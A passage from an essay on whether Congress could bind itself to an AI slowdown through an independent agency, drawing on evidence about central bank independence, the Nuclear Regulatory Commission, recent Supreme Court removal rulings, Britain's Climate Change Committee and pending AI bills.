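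Expectations could still matter for AI, as they do on the flood plain. Companies that expect the government to give in will order more chips and build more data centres, which raises the cost of leaving them idle. If this raises the cost of the slowdown from 10 to 15, the slowdown is no longer worthwhile even on the long-run judgement. An agency with a reputation for firmness might keep the cost down by discouraging some of that building.

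Measuring the agency's performance is a bigger difficulty. Inflation figures are published every month, so a government can tell fairly soon whether a central banker is doing the job, and Walsh's contract can refer to those figures. But an agency that prevented a disaster would leave the same record as one that held back harmless models for no reason, since in both cases the industry would be slower and there would be no disaster. A contract could reward what is visible, such as completed tests or fewer security incidents, but officials would then have a reason to concentrate on those and neglect the rare event the agency exists to prevent.

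Central banks can also correct many of their mistakes. A bank that raises interest rates too far can cut them at its next meeting, although a recession may already have done damage. Rogoff thinks central banks' slowness to use an escape clause in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer. If an AI agency lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. This is a reason to appoint a more cautious official than the formula implies. The effects of too much caution may also be hard to undo if a rival country takes the lead in the meantime.

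### Whether an agency should have this power at all

The models assume that it is acceptable for unelected officials to make the decision. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this in *Unelected Power* (2018). Politicians' own promises must lack credibility, or there is no reason to take the decision away from them. The legislature must be able to state a goal that it can monitor, and the public's preferences about that goal should be fairly settled. Experts should expect the agency's tools to work. The agency should not have to make big choices about society's values or who gains and loses.

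An AI slowdown meets the credibility condition but fits most of the others poorly. "Safe enough" lacks the precision of a goal like 2% inflation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown, but one poll doesn't show that this preference is settled. Choosing the overall pace of AI also means weighing jobs, growth and military advantage against risks that experts assess very differently.

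Tucker's conditions therefore favour a narrow delegation. Elected legislators would decide how much risk or growth in capabilities to accept, and the agency would decide whether a particular model or company had exceeded that limit. The agency could then uphold the limit when the government became impatient, without having to set it.

### What the bills in Congress would delegate

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give a federal body some say over frontier models. Hashim and colleagues compare three: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service; and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous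 models.

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would reportedly set up an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. Warner's earlier Secure AI Act, from July, would give the National Security Agency 21 days' access, but would not require the government's approval or force a company to fix anything, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Access on those terms gives officials information but no decision to make, so it can't serve as a commitment device.

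| Bill | Who would hold the power | Main power | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (Warner, July) | National Security Agency | Sees the model 21 days early | The company releases the model |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in Commerce | Oversees outside verifiers; government can block a model | The company can release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary and the department's AI testing centre, CAISI | Tests models, blocks releases, can limit growth in capabilities | No limit on growth |
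| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Licenses each advanced model | The company can't release the model |

None of these arrangements clearly gives the decision to someone more cautious than the government. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, but the president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security. If these officials share the president's β of 0.6, they will refuse the slowdown that costs 10, just as the president would. The agency's staff may be more cautious, since people who worry about AI are more likely to apply, but they wouldn't make the final decision.

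Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This test is close to the long-run judgement, with no extra weight on safety. But it doesn't specify how to compare a benefit this year with a harm several years away, and present bias would enter through that comparison.

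The same text lets the Under Secretary raise the compute and spending thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not lower them. As algorithms improve, models below the thresholds will become more capable, and the Under Secretary could not cover them without a new law. In *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow.

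One provision resembles Walsh's contract. Private verification organisations would assess the largest developers, and an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rewards honest warnings, but a verifier might respond by warning about everything.

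The SAFE AI Act comes closest to delegating a slowdown. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. However, the draft permits but does not require CAISI to set such limits, so an impatient official could keep postponing them from one year to the next. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator's delay would instead hold companies back, because a company has to wait until the regulator approves its model.

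All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), co-sponsor Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling". If a president pressed the Commerce Department to relax a federal limit, any stricter limit in California or New York would still apply, so the president would gain less from the override.

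Congress could also overrule the agency before it starts work. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Legislators with present bias will find it easy to vote for a burden that far off, and easy to postpone it as the date approaches, as the EU's legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

The Trump administration already runs an informal licensing system for new models, but as of mid-October it had not published the framework behind it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An administration can relax unpublished rules without anyone outside noticing, so almost nothing deters it from overriding them. The MONITOR Act would at least put a similar system into law.

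Senate leaders were discussing another version in September, which would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain unsafe models and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unless the final text also lets somebody challenge a decision to allow a model's release, the courts could correct the agency only for being too cautious.

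## What central banks show about delegation

Rogoff's model predicts that a country with a cautious, independent central banker will have lower inflation. Since about 1980, economists have been testing whether real central banks fit this pattern. Their work is probably the best evidence available on whether a government can bind itself by delegating a decision.

### Scoring independence

Researchers first had to measure independence without looking at inflation, or the test would have been circular. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 features from 0 to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term of under four years scores 0. A law scores 0 if the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally,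 and 0.83 if it allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. In the combined score, the governor's appointment and tenure count for 20%, control over policy for 15%, the bank's stated objectives for 15%, and limits on lending to the government for the remaining 50%.

They also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor, because practice can differ from the law. Argentina's law set a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor there lasted about a year.

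| Country | Legal score, 1980s | Changes of governor per year, 1950–89 | Average yearly inflation, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | about 50% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 0.93 | about 320% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3% |

On paper, Turkey's central bank was almost as independent as the Federal Reserve, and Argentina's was more than twice as independent as Japan's.

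In industrial countries, a central bank's legal independence did seem to matter. A legal independence score 0.4 higher, roughly the gap between Italy and Switzerland, was associated with inflation 2 to 3 percentage points lower. In developing countries, the score did not help explain inflation, but turnover among central bank governors explained a good deal of it. The estimates imply that if the average governor lasted 20 months instead of five years, inflation would be about 25% instead of 10%.

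Cukierman and colleagues suggest why turnover was the better guide. No law covers every dispute between a central bank and a ministry, and tradition or power settles the rest. A government that often replaces its governor can choose people who will do what it wants, and a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to start a policy that pays off after it. The link between turnover and inflation was clearest where governors lasted less than four years on average, about the length of an electoral cycle. Long tenure was weaker evidence of independence, since a compliant governor can also stay for decades.

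In the full sample, high turnover of central bank governors in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, but high inflation also predicted higher turnover. Turnover is therefore partly a result of inflation. The link still held when the researchers used only the part of turnover that they could predict from earlier decades and the law.

In industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for all of the law's apparent effect on inflation. The rules on the governor's tenure, the bank's authority over policy and its objectives added nothing significant. Perhaps this is because a lending limit blocks a particular route to inflation, printing money to cover a deficit, and doesn't depend on the governor's character.

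### Lower inflation without slower growth

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) made the case for independence that persuaded many policymakers. They compared sixteen rich OECD countries and found that politically controlled central banks tended to produce higher and more variable inflation. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* reprints their chart for 1955 to 1988, which clearly shows lower average inflation in countries with more independent central banks.

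A comparison of sixteen countries found no clear link between central bank independence and the level or variability of growth or unemployment. This is better than Rogoff's model predicts, since a central banker who is cautious about inflation should make output more variable. Either that effect is small or sixteen countries are too few to reveal it.

### Does independence cause low inflation?

The chart can't show that independence lowered inflation. In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen argued that central bank independence and low inflation both came from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and has the political influence to prevent it. In his view, where that sector is strong, inflation would have been low even without an independent bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists a similar objection, that a country's desire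 for stability may lead it to create an independent bank, in which case the bank itself may have made little difference.

Japan fits this account. Cukierman and colleagues attribute its low inflation to an unusually anti-inflationary Ministry of Finance, which had strong influence over a central bank with little legal independence.

Comparing inflation before and after a central bank reform can also give the reform too much credit. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, which covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, found that reforms tend to follow high inflation. Unusually high inflation often falls even without a reform.

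Later studies of more countries found weaker results than the early ones, and VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* called the evidence for the promised benefits "surprisingly limited". *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) then pooled 59 studies and found significant publication bias, meaning that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation.

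*More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2019) provides the most favourable recent evidence on central bank independence in poorer countries. It uses yearly scores of central banks' legal independence in 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, a period that includes most of the world's central bank reforms. Going from low to high legal independence was associated with inflation about 1 percentage point lower in autocracies and about 6 points lower in full democracies. The estimates control for income, trade, world inflation, political instability, fixed exchange rates and openness to foreign capital. The result also held under statistical methods designed to deal with reverse causation.

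None of those controls measures how much a country's banks or voters dislike inflation, so Posen's objection still has some force. But it explains the results in developing countries less easily, since many of them reformed on outside advice. Independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than the early charts suggest.

### Where reform works, and where the pressure goes

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argued in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008) that reform should matter most in countries where politicians face moderate checks. A ruler who faces few checks can ignore a new central bank law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later had ruinous inflation. Where politicians face strong checks, inflation is usually low already, as it was in Britain before the Bank of England became independent in the late 1990s.

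They tested this on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, leaving out Africa and the former socialist states. They grouped the countries by how tightly institutions constrained the executive, and compared each country before and after reform, allowing for worldwide trends. After reform, inflation was about 24 percentage points lower in countries with medium constraints, measured at the sample's average inflation rate of 58%. The fall was much smaller where inflation started lower. Countries with strong constraints showed no effect. Those with weak constraints usually showed none either, but the difference between the weak and medium groups was not always statistically significant.

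This seems to conflict with Garriga and Rodriguez's finding that independence works better in more democratic countries. But their sample excludes OECD members, which make up most of the group with strong constraints. Both studies may be measuring the same improvement as countries move from weak constraints to moderate ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues call their results correlations. Governments often reform the central bank as part of a larger programme against inflation, as Argentina did when it also tied its currency to the dollar, and the estimates can't separate the effect of central bank reform from the effects of the other measures.

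They also found that government spending rose after the central bank reform in countries with medium constraints, by about 1% of GDP immediately and by about 5% in the long run. They call this the seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one tool for winning support use another more heavily. The spending result is less reliable than the inflation result, and the budget balance did not change significantly, perhaps because these governments also raised more revenue.

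Colombian presidents faced political crises both before and after the central bank became independent in 1991. In the 1970s, President Misael Pastrana needed support after a disputed election and directed the bank to give firms easy credit, and inflation accelerated. In the mid-1990s, President Ernesto Samper needed support during a scandal over money from the Cali drug cartel, but he could no longer direct the bank. He raised public wages and military spending instead, and the bank raised interest rates enough to offset most of the effect on prices. This is close to the most convincing kind of evidence for a commitment device, because the government had a strong reason to want easy money and didn't get it, although it could still increase spending.

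A strict central bank can also make it cheaper for a government to overspend. Schreger, Yared and Zaratiegui (2024), in *Central Bank Credibility and Fiscal Responsibility*, give the example of Greece, where inflation averaged over 10% for two decades before the country adopted the euro. Inflation then fell sharply, lenders stopped fearing that it would erode the value of Greek debt, and interest rates dropped to historic lows. The government responded by borrowing heavily. In their model, a stricter central bank discourages government borrowing because the bank will raise interest rates to cancel out any stimulus, but it also lets the government borrow more because lenders trust the bank not to inflate the debt away. The second effect is stronger for a country that starts with a lax central bank and little access to credit.

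### Pressure behind the scenes

A government can also influence an independent bank without changing its law or dismissing anyone. The economist Carola Binder looked for this kind of pressure in reports on central banks around the world in *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021). Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, summarise her result as showing that pressure is the exception. Her count can only include pressure that an outside observer noticed, so pressure is probably more common than it shows.

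In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archival records to count personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Not every contact involves pressure, so Drechsel relied on the approach to the 1972 election, when other records show that Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by more than 8%, with no clear gain in output.

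That is a large effect for something that does not show up in a legal score. The evidence for it comes largely from one president and one chairman, in a decade when oil prices also pushed up inflation.

Politicians can also press a central bank to do what it already intended to do. Paul Volcker, who led the Fed from 1979 to 1987, recalled a meeting at which President Reagan sat silent while his chief of staff passed on an order not to raise interest rates before the election. Volcker said he was speechless because he "had no thoughts of tightening". An observer who knew about the order and saw that rates did not rise would have wrongly concluded that the Fed had given in.

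### Turkey's governors, 2019–2021

Turkey strengthened its central bank's independence in 2001, and inflation fell from over 50% to single digits within a few years. In 2018, a new presidential system gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan sole power to appoint the governor.

In July 2019, President Erdoğan dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, Murat Çetinkaya, by decree, and said that Çetinkaya had ignored repeated requests to cut interest rates. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut them sharply. The lira fell, and Erdoğan dismissed Uysal in November 2020. His successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main rate from 10.25% to 19% in four months. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

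The lira lost as much as 15% against the dollar when markets reopened. From September to December 2021, the fourth governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was rising. Official inflation rose from 16% in March 2021 to 36% in December and 85% in October 2022. Energy prices and the pandemic raised inflation nearly everywhere in those years, but in the euro area it peaked at just under 11%.

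The central bank changed governors three times in three years, the same rate as Argentina in the 1980s. Anyone tracking turnover with Cukierman and colleagues' measure would have had a warning by the end of 2020, well before the worst of the inflation.

It is less clear that this was impatience. Erdoğan said for years that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what most economists believe. If he meant it, he judged the benefits of low rates differently and would not have changed his mind in a calmer moment. The commitment device failed in either case, because he could remove the governor overnight.

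After the override, the lira fell within hours of markets opening. But people with savings and wages in lira bore most of the loss, and Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023. Soon afterwards he appointed officials who raised rates steeply.

The four questions for comparing commitment devices give different answers in Colombia, the United States and Turkey:

| Case | Did the costly moment come? | Did the government override? | By what route? | How long had the device lasted? |
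|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, mid-1990s | Yes | No, but spending rose | None | Still in force |
| United States, 1971–72 | Yes | In effect, with the law unchanged | Private pressure on the chairman | About 20 years since the Fed's 1951 agreement with the Treasury |
| Turkey, 2019–21 | Yes | Yes | Dismissal by decree | 18 years since the 2001 reform |

### Why politicians accepted strict central banks

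Many politicians have created strict central banks, which is puzzling if they want loose money before elections. The usual explanation is that they came to understand the economics and limited their own power for the public good. Dziuda and Pflueger instead suggest that they acted out of self-interest, because a strict central bank helps the party in power win re-election.

In their model, voters know roughly how competent the present government is but not how competent a challenger would be. A strict central bank favours the incumbent in two ways. It limits the inflation a poor government causes, which makes keeping that government more bearable. It also does less to protect jobs if the challenger turns out to be a disaster, which makes electing the challenger riskier.

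They compared this with 91 elections in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. Leaders were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be re-elected where the central bank's legal mandate for price stability was one standard deviation stricter. Among countries that joined the euro, those whose mandates tightened more also tended to see a larger rise in re-elections. Dziuda and Pflueger don't claim to have proved cause and effect, and the euro brought many other changes at the same time.

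The same politician still has a reason to press for lower rates once the banker is in office. Surprise inflation reduces unemployment before the election, and voters may take this as a sign of competence. In the model, voters expect the government to try this and the central bank offsets the pressure, so it has no effect, but the government applies it anyway.

This may explain why independence spread, but it explains the present threat to it less well. Dziuda and Pflueger cite Turkey and the United States as signs that independence is fragile, and the American dispute has reached the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the president's power to remove a Fed governor. They suggest that weaker institutions and norms might strengthen the urge to interfere. But in their model, the government cannot dismiss the banker it appoints. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a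 politician appoints a strict banker to reassure voters and then dismisses that banker when rates rise, as Erdoğan did with Ağbal.

### What carries over to an agency with no inflation figure

Nearly all of these studies measure a central bank's success by inflation, so their estimates don't show how much an AI agency would achieve. Some of the other findings depend less on a published measure of success.

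Turnover is the most useful of these measures. Anyone can check how long an agency's heads stay in office and whether they leave soon after refusing the government something. An average tenure of less than one electoral cycle at an AI agency would be a warning, even if nobody could tell whether AI had become safer. Long tenure would be only weak reassurance, as it was for central banks.

The result on lending limits suggests specifying what the agency and the government may not do, in addition to protecting the agency's head. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a ban on exempting a company from testing, or a rule that the agency must publish every exemption, either of which an outsider could check. The evidence for this is weaker, because Garriga and Rodriguez found that all the main parts of a central bank law helped in developing countries, including the rules on the governor and the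 bank's objectives.

The seesaw effect should also apply to AI. A government that has lost control over the pace of frontier models could still subsidise data centres, speed up their power connections or move the work into a military programme that the agency doesn't supervise. The agency could then enforce its limit on every company and still fail to slow AI much, just as Colombia's central bank held down prices while the government spent more. Anyone judging whether the agency binds the government would therefore have to look at those other policies too.

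Central bank reform did little in countries with strong checks because ordinary politics already kept inflation low. Ordinary politics has not obviously kept AI development at a cautious pace in the United States or Europe, so an independent AI agency might make more difference there than central bank reform did.

The political support for central banks may not carry over to an AI agency. Voters notice prices, lenders lose money when inflation rises, and a currency can fall within hours of a bad decision. In Dziuda and Pflueger's model, a strict banker helps the government only because voters can judge ministers by the state of the economy. With an AI agency, voters would have nothing comparable to judge. Markets would not reliably react badly if a president dismissed the agency's head, and share prices might even rise.

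## Protecting an agency from the government that created it

A president could probably dismiss the head of an AI agency without causing a fall in the currency or a voter backlash, so the law would have to provide most of the deterrent to overriding the agency. Legislators usually start with removal protection, a rule that the government can dismiss an official only for stated causes such as misconduct. But a government can regain control of an agency in several other ways without repealing the law that created it.

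### Six routes back to control

| Route | Usual protection | Sign that the protection is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the head | Fixed term and removal protection | The head leaves soon after refusing the government something |
| Leaving posts vacant | The old head stays until a successor arrives | Acting heads for months, or too few members to hold a vote |
| Cutting the budget | Fees from industry, or funding for several years at a time | Cuts that follow an unwelcome decision |
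| Changing the mandate | A purpose written into the statute | A new name or mission without a vote in the legislature |
| Making the agency clear its rules with the executive | An exemption in the statute, or a duty to publish drafts before review | Drafts that disappear for months or come back changed without explanation |
| Driving out technical staff | Civil service protection and competitive pay | Senior experts leave and the agency relies on companies' own tests |

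A government will normally escape a slowdown by whichever route harms it least. In the running example, the government gains 1.6 by escaping, so a law that makes it lose 5.6 for dismissing an official achieves nothing if it loses only 0.5 by leaving the post vacant. Leaving posts vacant can do a government very little harm. For example, Congress created a board in 2010 to hold down Medicare's costs, and no president ever filled a seat on it.

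### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had most of the usual protections. Congress set it up in 1975 to keep the safety regulator apart from the officials who promote nuclear power. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to one party, and the law allows a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

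Critics had long called the NRC too cautious. In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors the agency had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Safety advocates instead blame the low number on cheap natural gas and a lack of finance, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026).

Congress had already acted on the complaint in 2024, when large majorities from both parties passed the ADVANCE Act. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Legislators changed the mandate in an open vote after years of debate, so it is hard to call the change impatient. If a regulator's caution does more harm than good, legislators exercising long-run judgement would correct it.

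Trump used quicker routes. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to a White House office for review. Camacho reports that the NRC now publishes draft rules only after that office agrees to them, and that the president settles any disagreement. The May order added 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs and called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations.

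On the evening of 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to say that his position was terminated. His term ran until 2029, and no president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), did not allege misconduct but said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

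The NRC also lost more than a tenth of its staff within a year, and about a third of those who left took buyouts. Its general counsel resigned and was replaced by someone from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House.

The new rules followed in 2026. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel called perhaps the most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finished a rule that lets developers reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors, although the NRC still evaluates each commercial project itself (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). In November it limited its independent safety committee's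 reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

A president took control of a regulator that had been independent for fifty years, and did most of it in only about five months. This doesn't prove that American reactors will be less safe, and serious accidents are too rare to settle the question soon.

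The override caused problems for Trump's administration, but they came months after the decisions that caused them, so they were a weak deterrent. The American Nuclear Society, which wants more reactors, warned that arbitrary dismissals could delay them by creating uncertainty, Utility Dive reported. The White House review also held up a rule on fusion power. The commissioners had been ready to publish it in May 2025, but it was still under review the following February.

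Removal protection was still valid law when Hanson was dismissed. But an official whom a president dismisses unlawfully has to go to court, and the president controls the agency in the meantime.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The main precedent for removal protection was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a commissioner merely over political differences. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case, then ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

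In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts based the Supreme Court's majority opinion on the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to enforce the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. He also argued that the first Congress had settled the matter in 1789, when it treated dismissal as part of the president's own power.

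The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies. Chief Justice Roberts counted all three as executive power and concluded that the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will. He left for later cases whether the same applies to other bodies, including the Tax Court and offices whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature".

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the constitution doesn't give the president unlimited power to remove officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling in creating agencies. She listed the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. She added that requiring members from both parties does little if a president can dismiss every member from the other party. The FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

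It is unclear how far down an agency's ranks the ruling reaches. Jones Day (2026) reads it as covering the heads of executive agencies, but as allowing similar arguments about junior officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad". If ordinary staff lose their protection too, a president could remove the engineers who write an unwelcome safety report as well as the official who signs it.

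Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the ruling's consequences. Congress gave independent agencies great power on the understanding that presidents would not control them. Presidents now control them, and a president would probably veto any bill to take that power back. Congress may therefore need two-thirds of both houses to recover a power it can hand over with a simple majority.

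### *Trump v. Cook*

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve by voting 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, one of its governors, stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts again wrote for the Supreme Court majority, and he relied on history. The Continental Congress had printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. To restore trust, Roberts wrote, it had to "tie its own hands" and give the power to create money to a bank run by directors it did not control. Alexander Hamilton wanted the next such bank, in 1791, to be able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which is close to a description of present bias. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks.

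The majority also read the words "for cause" as placing some limits on dismissal. The president must tell a governor what the evidence is and allow a reply, and courts can then consider how serious the alleged misconduct was and whether it related to the job. Trump can try again to dismiss Cook by following these steps.

Justice Thomas would have either declined to decide the constitutional question or struck down the Federal Reserve's protection as well. Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to deciding so much on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought the Federal Reserve's constitutional status was outside the case and saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The tension is real, because an economist would justify the independence of the Federal Reserve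 and of other agencies by the same argument, that politicians give in to short-term pressure. The Court accepts that argument only where the founders did.

### What the rulings mean for an AI regulator

The main bills in Congress would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Little changes for such a regulator, because the president could already dismiss the officials in charge.

A separate AI commission would now be almost as exposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". Refusing a company permission to release a model is a clear example. The founders left no precedent for an independent AI regulator. Congress also can't safely rely on the Federal Reserve's protection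 by giving the Fed the job, because Roberts added in a footnote that the ruling did not approve new powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

The veto problem Gorsuch describes makes this worse. If Congress creates a strong AI regulator, expecting it to be cautious, a later president could use its licences to reward friendly companies and punish others. Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority to stop the president. Anyone who supports a strong regulator only because it would be independent should perhaps prefer a weaker one, or a rule that gives it less discretion.

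### The UK Climate Change Committee

American law may still allow Congress to protect the members of a body that only investigates and advises. Britain has had such a body, the Climate Change Committee, since 2008. The Climate Change Act commits the country to a target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 and to a series of five-year limits, known as carbon budgets, which ministers set about twelve years ahead. The committee, a small group of mostly scientists and economists, recommends each limit. Ministers can choose a different one, but they must publish their reasons. They must also reply every year to the committee's report to Parliament on their progress.

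Ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets, which run to 2037, at the level the committee recommended. The fourth was the best test of the arrangement. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department resisted the proposed emissions limit for 2023 to 2027, and the cabinet accepted it only with a review in 2014 that might have loosened it. The committee advised that circumstances had not changed enough to justify loosening the limit, and ministers kept it. This is close to the most convincing kind of evidence that a commitment device works, but it is weaker because in 2014 the burden was still nine years away.

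Ministers followed the committee's advice less reliably on measures with near-term costs. In 2015 they scrapped a plan to make all new homes zero-carbon. In September 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and weakened the plan to phase out gas boilers. The committee warned that these changes would make the targets harder to meet. The next government restored the 2030 date for cars. In July 2024, the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed by 2030.

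Britain met its first three carbon budgets, but the recession after 2008 and the decline of coal made that easier, so meeting them is weak evidence that the Climate Change Act constrained governments.

Court rulings have strengthened the Act somewhat. In 2022 and again in 2024, campaigners persuaded the High Court that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements, and ministers had to produce new ones. The court could make ministers show how their policies would keep emissions within the legal limit, but it could not make them adopt any particular policy.

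The committee was also vulnerable to recapture. After its chair left in June 2023, an interim chair led it for about two years. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which a parliamentary majority could do with an ordinary law. Still, seventeen years after the Act passed, the party had to announce a repeal in public, whereas Trump could remove Hanson by email.

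### The US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute, the American government's AI testing body, also had only an advisory role, and no statute established it. President Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The institute tested models by agreement with their makers, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements in August 2024.

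Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the institute's director left a few weeks later. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. The original mission had lasted about nineteen months, and Lutnick could change it without a vote or a hearing.

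This was probably not impatience, since the new administration thought the old one had exaggerated the risks.

CAISI kept testing models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. By late 2026, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act wanted to give CAISI power to limit the growth of capabilities. A government that changes an agency's mission may leave its expertise intact, and a later government can use that expertise. That is harder once many staff have left, which is a reason to watch departures more closely than mission statements.

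### What American law still allows

Even without removal protection for an agency's members, Congress can make overriding the agency slower and more public. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable rules on agency procedure. Congress could therefore require a quorum or a supermajority for any decision, though the Service warns that either could leave an agency slow or unable to act.

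Whether that protects a slowdown depends on what happens if the agency does not act. If a commission has to vote to block a model, a president can prevent it from doing so by leaving seats empty, but if a company needs the commission's approval to release a model, empty seats keep the model off the market. Suppose the law required four of five members to relax a limit. A president who dismissed two opponents would then be unable to relax it until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement, so the dismissals would delay the change.

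Several other protections remain, each with a weakness:

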